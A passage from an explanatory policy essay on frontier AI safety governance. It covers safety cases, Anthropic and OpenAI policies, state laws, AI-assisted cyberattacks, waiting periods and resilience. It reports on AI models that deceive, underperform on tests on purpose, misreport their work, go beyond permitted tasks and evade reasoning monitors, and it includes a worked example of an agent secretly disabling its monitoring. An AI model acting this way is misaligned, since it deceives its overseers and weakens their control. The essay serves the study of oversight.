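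The company can also move the boundary. In August, OpenAI's full coverage of training and evaluations with tools began at Sol. In October, OpenAI promised full coverage of training and evaluations only from Astra upwards, and coverage of "most" work for models above GPT-5.5 Thinking. The difference may only be in wording, and monitoring in other areas had expanded. But an outsider could not tell from the two descriptions whether a model at Sol's level still had the same protection.

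## Can developers be required to show that a model is safe?

A developer can apply good baseline safeguards without knowing whether they are enough. A stricter rule would reverse the burden of proof by letting the developer train, use or release a model only after arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. This makes the most difference when evidence is missing. If nobody has tested whether a model could sabotage its developer's work, a conditional safety policy in its original form lets the developer go ahead because no test has shown a danger, while the stricter rule makes the developer wait for evidence that the risk is low.

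Developers usually plan to meet this burden with a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries, including car making and healthcare, have since adopted them. Regulations from 1992 made them compulsory for Britain's offshore oil and gas installations.

### Building a small safety case

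A safety case needs a claim precise enough to be wrong. Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new coding agent that can change the company's software. An agent with bad aims might disable the system that monitors it. The company expects to give the agent 100,000 tasks over six months and claims that the chance of the agent secretly disabling the monitoring in that time is below 1%.

The company then splits the claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions behind it. Developers mostly argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model would not try. This example uses all three arguments, with invented figures.

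| Argument | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot | The agent lacks the skill to disable the monitoring | Testers told it to do so on a copy of the system, and it failed all 300 times | It tried its hardest and had the tools it will have at work |
| Safeguards prevent it | Reviewers would block the change | Staff planted 100 harmful changes, and reviewers caught 97 | The agent's changes would be no harder to spot than the staff's |
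| Would not | The agent will hardly ever try | Investigators found no attempts in 30,000 trial tasks | They would have recognised an attempt, and the agent will behave the same way in real work |

If something never happens in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts its true rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The agent's success rate is therefore probably below 1 in 100, and it probably tries in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. Taking those upper limits, the expected number of successful sabotages is

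tasks × chance of an attempt × chance that it works × chance that reviewers miss it

= 100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 3/100 = 0.003

This is a chance of about 0.3%, well below the company's limit. No single argument would have been enough. Without the reviewers, for example, the expected number would be 0.1, ten times the limit.

But suppose the agent recognised the 300 trials as tests and failed on purpose, and could actually disable the monitoring one time in five. An agent that skilled might also hide its changes better than the staff hid theirs, so suppose reviewers would miss half of them. The expected number of successful sabotages within six months is then 100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/5 × 1/2, which is 1, even though the company has the same evidence as before. Two assumptions failed together because both depended on the agent being less skilled than it was. A reader of a safety case should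 therefore examine the assumptions at least as closely as the test results, and check whether one mistake could make several of them false.

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy drops the fixed lists of controls for future capability levels, which the company had found too rigid. At each of its four thresholds, Anthropic instead calls for a "strong argument" that a particular kind of harm will not become significantly more likely.

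For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, a developer would have to argue that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects this argument to be fairly simple at first, relying mostly on what the models cannot do. As that argument becomes harder to maintain, the developer would add restrictions, code review and monitoring, and provide evidence that the models do not tend to deceive or sabotage people. The standard is even higher for automated research. By then AI systems might be doing much of the work behind the safety case, so the developer would have to consider whether those systems had tampered with the evidence.

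This only partly reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make strong arguments for safety, but says it cannot commit to doing so alone. It promises to require a strong argument, and to delay its own work if necessary, when it has or will soon have a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection. In other situations, it can go ahead with a weaker argument.

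The recommendations also apply only once a model reaches a capability threshold. If a test wrongly places a model below the threshold, they do not call for the argument. The October 2024 version went further by requiring an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds.

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are broader, covering every model it offers to the public. In each report, the company must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by rivals' models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight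 body, must also approve it.

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out so much that a public reader could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete version of the report and publish their own assessment, including any disagreements. Anthropic declared the research threshold met in November 2026, so whether a review is required now depends mainly on how much the company redacts. A reviewer's criticism can embarrass Anthropic, but the policy does not require the reviewer's approval before a release.

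### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

OpenAI moved towards putting the burden of proof on developers after the Hugging Face incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before starting the large training run it held back in August 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

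Bu Shuqing (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure OpenAI was putting in place. The safety case for a training run covers how the company trains the model to behave, isolates it, and monitors it. Another staff member then looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

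The dissent is a useful addition because it gives somebody the job of finding what the training team missed. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff or the public use a model.

In November, OpenAI described reviews that fill some of that gap, one before staff use a model and one before its public release. During research OpenAI is less sure how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once people use the model for practical work, it has more access, and OpenAI depends more on the model's own alignment and on controls built into the product. At each stage the company asks whether the protections together are enough for that model and its level of access. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's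 board provides oversight.

Both companies therefore now ask for some arguments whatever the tests show, but capability thresholds still decide much of what those arguments must achieve.

| Requirement | What applies without a dangerous capability finding | What still depends on a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | A safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run | Some of the security and monitoring the run needs |
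| OpenAI's stage reviews | A review before staff use and another before release | The safeguards required for High and Critical models |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | An assessment of every public model | Mandatory outside review |
| Anthropic's industry recommendations | Nothing | The strong argument itself |

OpenAI also continues to rate its models under the Preparedness Framework. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, rated Critical in cybersecurity and was the first model OpenAI had released that rated High in AI self-improvement.

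### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can hold back a model because of how it tends to behave, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

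OpenAI's reasons all concerned the model's behaviour, not a newly discovered dangerous ability. The previous Astra was already at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had released it with safeguards. A policy based only on capability thresholds could have treated the two models alike.

The fault was closely related to something OpenAI wanted. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work is done. A model that learns to push past obstacles may also push past limits a user set on purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to find the right balance.

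OpenAI did withhold a product, but this did not severely test its willingness to do so. An agent that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a risk, and Mowshowitz notes that Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI had released the previous Astra less than a month earlier, so customers already had a strong model. The company also expected to recover much of its investment. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI would look for the cause and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

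Outsiders also cannot tell exactly what standard the model failed, because OpenAI has not published a pass mark. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the original Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That may be a much milder fault than the deception in GPT-6.1, but outsiders cannot check why one model was acceptable and the other was not.

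### When the evidence is weak

A safety case that cites a poor test has the same weakness as the test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions a developer makes when it uses capability tests to argue that a model is safe. As in their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about this approach when the risk is misuse by people than when it is a model acting on its own.

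| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every important route to harm | Possible to justify if they can find every route that attackers could find | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people do not |
| A model that fails the test task would also fail at the real harm | Possible to justify with enough expert knowledge | Unclear, because the model may succeed by a method that does not need the tested skill |
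| Testers have brought out the model's full ability | Possible to justify if they have much better access than attackers | Unclear, because the model may underperform on purpose or respond to methods nobody knows |

An argument about future models also depends on the assumption that warning signs will appear early enough. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can robustly justify this assumption.

They propose that regulators make developers publish these assumptions and defend them to outside experts. Development of a high-risk system should stop if tests show an unacceptable danger or if the experts find the defence inadequate. A missing justification would have the same effect as a bad test result, as a reversed burden of proof requires. Applied strictly in 2024, the rule would have blocked any high-risk system whose safety case needed tests to rule out harm by the model on its own. A developer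 could rely less on those tests by arguing from isolation or human review, but it would then have to show that the isolation and the reviewers could cope with the model.

OpenAI has asked an outside group, Apollo Research, to examine an argument that its models would not subvert its safeguards. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that Apollo will assess during a four-month project:

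- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims support one another well because they draw on different evidence. If a model behaved well only in tests, for example, its misbehaviour might still show up in records of its everyday work. But the claims can also fail together. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the original Astra, which weakens the evidence from tests. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes a clean record of internal use harder to trust. OpenAI would need stronger evidence from elsewhere to stay as confident in its conclusion.

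A safety case can also leave out a danger that its author never thought of. OpenAI acknowledges that its repeated tests cover only known risks and selected environments. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the September guidelines rely too much on listing risks and dealing with each in turn. A colleague who writes a dissent might add a missing danger to the list, but people who work together tend to overlook the same things.

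The company also assesses its own safety cases, so the commercial pressure that affects its decisions about thresholds can affect these too. Giving the head of safety a veto helps, but that person works for the same chief executive as the people who want to release the model. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, has criticised AI safety cases for their bad effects on how people reason. He would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence.

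### What older industries do differently

Other industries have dealt with some of these problems for decades. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer compare those industries' methods with the frameworks that five AI companies had at the time. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, where Barnett and Thiergart also worked.

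The petroleum industry often separates risks that a company has formally recorded from those it has not. Managers must either sign off a recorded risk or have a plan to reduce it, and accident investigations are partly meant to find risks that should be recorded. Nuclear operators build in so many backups that a plant can often recover even from several failures that nobody has seen before. NASA frequently publishes its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk at which it would stop.

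Collman and colleagues found that none of the five AI frameworks described a way to quantify risk. They want each company to estimate its total risk, how likely its tests are to miss something, and how reliable its safeguards are, and to state how much remaining risk it will accept. In March 2025, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a company should justify such an omission by showing that the risk is below a stated level, and that a lack of understanding is a reason for more caution.

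The numbers would be guesses, because nobody has a record of sabotage by AI comparable to the long records nuclear engineers have of how often pumps and valves fail. A figure such as 0.3% could look far more reliable than it is. Collman and colleagues accept that the estimates would be rough, but argue that other people can criticise and improve a guess once a company has published it. They believe that continued development is very likely to end in disaster, so they expect honest figures to be alarming. A reader who thinks the risk is small could still want to see them. Anthropic's Risk Reports now provide the overall assessment and the weighing of risks against benefits, although its policy does not require a numerical estimate.

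Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice behind it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before it enters service only add to the evidence for its safety. Many proposed AI safety cases instead focus on release and argue that the developer could not find anything wrong.

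The York researchers would instead start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. For each danger, a developer would first try to remove the cause, then make the harm less likely or less severe, and finally record the risk that remains and who has accepted it. For example, a developer that wants to stop a model from helping with weapons cannot remove every dangerous fact from the enormous amount of training text, so it trains the model to refuse and adds further protection for when refusals fail. It then has to record what could still go wrong, including side effects such as increased sycophancy, which the usual method of training on human feedback can cause.

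OpenAI's September guidelines follow some of this advice, since they require an argument during training. In older industries, a safety case can become a formality, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved had assumed all along that the aircraft was safe.

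### Would a strict burden stop useful models?

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never contribute to a catastrophe. A law that demanded such proof would keep every frontier model off the market, including those that help people find new medicines or repair insecure software. Policymakers therefore have to decide how strong a developer's argument for safety must be.

British safety regulation requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues suggest this principle for AI because an ordinary calculation of risks against benefits fails if one possible outcome is infinitely bad, since even a tiny chance of it would outweigh any benefit. On its own, though, the principle could excuse a large risk that was very expensive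 to reduce, so a developer would also need an upper limit on the risk it may impose.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, one clean test result leaves a chance of about 5% that a model is dangerous. A stricter regulator might allow a model to go without strong safeguards only if that chance is below 2%. The developer would then need clean results from two equally good, independent tests.

| | One clean result needed | Two clean results needed |
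|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models cleared, out of 200 | 40 | 8 |
| Safe models held back, out of 800 | 80 | 152 |

The stricter standard catches 32 more dangerous models and holds back 72 more safe ones. Developers of the safe models could still release them by showing that safeguards would prevent the harm, so the standard might only delay their release and add some protection. But if no affordable safeguard is good enough, the public loses a safe and useful model.

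Reviews at each stage reduce this drawback. A developer that cannot yet justify a public release may be able to justify studying the model in isolation, and that research may produce the evidence needed for release. The developer still needs a sound argument that the isolation will work, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

Small companies could struggle to pay for the analysis. Anthropic recommends sparing them unnecessary work and letting a developer cover a broad group of models with one argument. Collman and colleagues concede that compulsory safety practices cause "real friction on innovation". They note that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt existed. Society could learn from those accidents because no car crash could destroy civilisation. By the same reasoning, a heavy burden makes little sense for a model whose worst failures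 would be small and reversible, but much more sense for one that could help start a pandemic.

A company that accepts the burden of proof alone may fall behind its competitors, which was also Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman propose common standards that would require every company to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a capability threshold. The threshold would be based partly on perplexity, and the first test of a company's safeguards would focus on whether people can still monitor its models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Because the duty to prove safety applies only at the threshold, a model could become much more capable without triggering it. OpenAI also hasn't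 said who would enforce the standards, and if companies judged their own proof, they could always find it sufficient.

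## What protection does not depend on a developer's own tests?

Capability tests, baseline safeguards and safety cases only work if a developer chooses to use them, so they do nothing about a model whose developer has no safety policy. They do little about a model that anyone can download and change, and they miss harm that builds up across society without showing in a test of any single model. Protection against these dangers has to come from outside the developer.

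### Attacks with tools that anyone can get

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers use software that directs AI agents through a break-in, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Security professionals originally used such tools to test defences. Attackers now combine them with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Artex, the most prominent tool, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

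The NCSC found that these attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, typically leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The tools help because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. None of this requires an ability near OpenAI's Critical threshold. Even if all developers of open models had adopted conditional policies, their tests might have correctly found the models to be below the threshold, and the attacks would still have gone ahead.

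Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot see or stop people connecting it to an attack tool. Open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, but perhaps not by much. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says the frontier is at most a few months ahead of what the public can use. Australia's cyber agency warned earlier in 2026 that cheap open-weight models could rediscover many of the software flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Rediscovering a flaw can be much easier than finding it first, because researchers already know where to look. Still, the agency concluded that it was no longer safe to assume attackers would be many months behind.

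Repairing the flaws that attackers exploit works whichever AI model they use. A careful developer that holds back a dangerous model gives defenders some time, but it cannot remove the danger. Suppose careful developers' models account for 30% of AI-assisted attacks, and their safeguards stop 90% of those. The total falls by 27% (0.3 × 0.9), or by less if some attackers switch to an open model.

### Legal duties based on size

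Lawmakers can regulate a developer that has no safety policy by imposing duties on every company above a certain size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. New York's RAISE Act will cover large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

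| Rule | What it requires without a capability finding | What it leaves to the developer's framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers | The capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to them |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
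| Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to those in the other two states, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Many of the safety commitments that an auditor can check |
| EU Code of Practice | An assessment of systemic risks, a framework for the EU's AI Office, and reports of serious incidents | How much risk the company considers acceptable |

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU Code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. California's law also requires a framework to cover internal deployment, as Stelling and colleagues note, so it addresses some of the harm that can occur before release.

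The laws make it harder for a company to have no policy, or to abandon one quietly, but they do much less to ensure that the policy is good. Transformer argued for this design in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. It argued that companies under competitive pressure will ignore promises that nobody enforces, so the law should make them keep a policy. But experts did not yet know which capabilities to test for or which safeguards would work, so it thought it was too early to write particular thresholds into law. It also warned that if a government waited for a model to cross a threshold before it started legislating, it might need another two years to pass a law.

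A law built on company frameworks inherits their weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues think the frameworks of 2025 were more useful for improving a company's own practice than for holding it to account. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

A company can also write one document for the law and another for its own use. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticises Anthropic for producing a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) similarly keeps practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework, separate from its Frontier Governance Framework. This separation lets a company try ambitious safeguards without risking a fine if they fail, but the legal penalty may then apply only to its more modest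 promises.

Size is easy to check, and a model cannot hide it by doing badly on a test. However, size is only a rough guide to danger, because a small company could train a dangerous specialised model, and extra computing during use now makes models much more capable. The laws also have little effect on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a US federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas. He also thinks a company that complies with AI law should still be liable when it carelessly causes harm. Mowshowitz agrees with both points and with Amodei's view that liability alone is not enough. A company that caused a catastrophe might owe far more than it could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would not fully reflect the risk.

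No such federal law exists yet. Legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but this could change when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so the White House might still resist a bill that passed Congress.

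### Incident reports and outside inspectors

A record of real incidents can reveal dangers that testers missed. It can also correct exaggerated fears. The NCSC's 2026 review draws on 337 cyber incidents. Its main finding, as summarised in techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, is that most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses. The NCSC saw no case in which AI had made a new class of attack possible. A capability test could not have established this, because it does not measure how criminals use a model.

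Incident reports help most when tests missed a dangerous ability or when the ability grew after release. If attackers connect a model to a tool that didn't exist at the time of testing, the first few victims can warn everyone else by reporting the attacks. Reports are much less useful against a single catastrophe, because the first report would come too late.

Reporting rules also depend on somebody noticing the incident. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers it, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover that its agent had entered the Australian medical portal. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, with a further category for models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. A company may therefore have no duty to report a break-in that hurt nobody, although such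 near misses are what other developers most need to learn from. If a criminal runs an open model on their own computer, only the victim is in a position to report anything.

Outside inspectors can look for problems before they cause harm. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company accept "embedded evaluators", independent specialists with continuing access like that of an employee. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that they could publish their findings independently, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security.

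Anthropic was the first to commit to outside assessment, and OpenAI said it would do the same. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic. Its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic gave outsiders a figure that did not come from the company.

Embedded evaluators address two failures of conditional policies, because they can judge unclear results without having a product to sell and can see whether a company is keeping its promises. They also watch training, so they may find a problem that a test before release would catch too late. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a company could narrow it further or end it, and the developers that most need inspection may be the least likely to agree to it.

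Mandatory audits would remove that last problem, but they need a standard that a company can fail. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own procedures, they would approve a weak policy as readily as a strong one. To judge the risk itself, they would need access to the models and enough expertise to disagree with the people who built them.

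### A waiting period between models

Another approach is to limit the pace of development so that testing and safeguards have time to catch up. Two of the five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) have this purpose; the other three are risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators. Amodei's main concern is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this has not happened yet, but AI already does a growing share of the company's development work.

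Amodei suggests that after a company trains a new frontier model, it should wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to help build more capable ones. The wait would begin whether or not a test had found anything dangerous, so it would give some protection against a false negative. It would also directly address harm during internal use. A 60-day wait would give Anthropic time to finish its 30-day risk analysis before using the model to help build its successor.

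Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which could end before the analysis is due. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said no safety incident caused the delay. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number does not measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests a developer can use extra weeks well.

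A 60-day waiting period might slow progress toward artificial superintelligence (ASI) less than it seems. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to superintelligence | Days of delay per day of waiting |
|---|---|---|
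| 14 days | 37 days | 2.6 |
| 60 days | 126 days | 2.1 |

The delay is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In September Amodei had argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If each day of waiting continued to add 2.1 days of delay, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, since the ratio falls as the wait grows. These figures depend on one forecast of how AI research will speed up. A short wait could still be worthwhile because it would allow time to study each model before it gains influence over the next.

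Some researchers doubt that there is much to slow down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who thinks the big companies are joining a "hype train". Another critic, Giansiracusa, sees the growing share of code written by AI as a sign only that the technology is helpful. That was a fair objection to figures about code, but METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help is harder to dismiss. Even so, a doubling in speed is much less than an AI building its successor without human help.

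A pacing rule also has to cover competitors. Amodei thinks governments may have to exempt companies from parts of competition law before the companies can agree on limits together. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the political prospects look poor. Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's president, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei has also suggested checkpoints, but these would again depend on tests, because a model that reached a capability threshold would need evidence of certain safety properties before going further.

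### The argument for a general pause

A pause in development would not depend on a test finding a danger. In 2023 Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The argument for a pause is that if nobody can reliably tell whether the next model is dangerous, or be sure that safeguards will be ready if it is, developers should not build it until they can. A pause that covered everyone would also remove the fear of falling behind, which was Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its promise to stop even if others did not.

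Amodei did not sign the letter. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that he thought the models of the time were not capable enough to act coherently in the world or to deceive people to any significant degree. AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, also criticized the letter, arguing that it focused on hypothetical future threats and ignored misuse that was already happening.

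Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and Amodei believes that developers can build it safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included every relevant country. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could no longer build AI safely. This is the stronger objection, because a company that relies on uncertain tests might not realise when it should stop.

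A pause would prevent dangers from models that do not exist yet, but it would not have stopped the attacks of autumn 2026, which used models that criminals already had. People would also keep finding better ways to use existing models. And governments would have to detect secret training runs, which becomes harder if developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

### Making harm harder to cause

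Resilience is the ability to withstand a shock, adapt and recover. RAND (2026), a research organisation, argues in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* that resilience should be the central goal of AI policy because experts disagree so much about how AI will develop. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence in addition to making the models themselves behave well. They call resilience the most neglected part of that defence.

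In cybersecurity, much of this work is ordinary maintenance. The NCSC believes that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It advises organisations to identify which of their systems are visible from the internet, close those that outsiders don't need, and limit how many requests an account can make. Organisations can also plant false passwords where no legitimate user would look, so that they can detect an agent that tries one. For now, the attack tools are noisy and fairly easy to spot, though future versions may be stealthier.

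The longer-term answer is to write software that rules out whole classes of flaw, because people cannot find and repair every flaw as fast as AI can discover them. This takes years, and the organisations most at risk can least afford it. In November the British government announced a £2.4 million fund that gives small businesses 75% off a basic security certificate. Automated defence may help eventually, but ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* explains that a defender's agent must avoid breaking the business it protects, a limit that an attacker's agent does not have. Better technology will not remove this disadvantage, so the NCSC expects that defence might struggle to keep up.

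Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An attacker with good advice still has to obtain the DNA from a supplier, a step that the laboratory trial with 153 novices did not include. Many suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but an attacker can look for one that does not or divide an order among several. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. A software update then caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions.

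Resilience covers the widest range of failures in conditional policies. Screening works whether a test missed the danger, the developer had no policy, or the attacker used an open model. Resilience is also the only one of these approaches that addresses slow social harm. Kapoor and colleagues plan to study how AI disrupts work and how institutions could adapt, which would involve looking for damage in society that a test of a model would not find. But resilience offers little help when a model sabotages its own developer's research. It is also weak against a fast-spreading disease, because people can't be vaccinated overnight the way software can be updated.

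### Should governments act before the evidence arrives?

These proposals reflect a dispute about how much evidence should come before a rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in ineffective measures, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Transformer points out that for the worst dangers, conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Conditional policies were meant as a compromise, but they are much less attractive if the tests remain ambiguous.

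AI as Normal Technology argues that a rule needs stronger justification the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The essay compares AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on those weapons required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they worked as well as they did because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, so governments that wanted to keep dangerous models out of circulation would need ever stricter measures, perhaps including licences for each release and bans on open weights. The essay concludes that if such measures delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, governments should focus on preparing for its arrival.

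Several of the measures above would be worth having even if the worst fears about AI never come true. Ordinary hackers exploit the same flaws as AI agents, so a hospital that fixes them benefits either way. Incident reporting is a small burden for a large company. A 60-day wait is a larger one because it delays useful products as well as dangerous ones, and a general pause would be a very large one if the danger turned out to be small. *AI as Normal Technology* accepts that precaution is sometimes right and describes evaluation before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

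The disagreement is therefore over licences, limits on open weights, and pauses. Whether these are worthwhile depends partly on how long they would delay a dangerous capability and partly on whether people could use that time. A few months is long enough to fix many of the software flaws a new model can find, but far too short to prepare a country for an engineered pandemic. The case for restricting models is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, even though the evidence of danger is less clear in biology.
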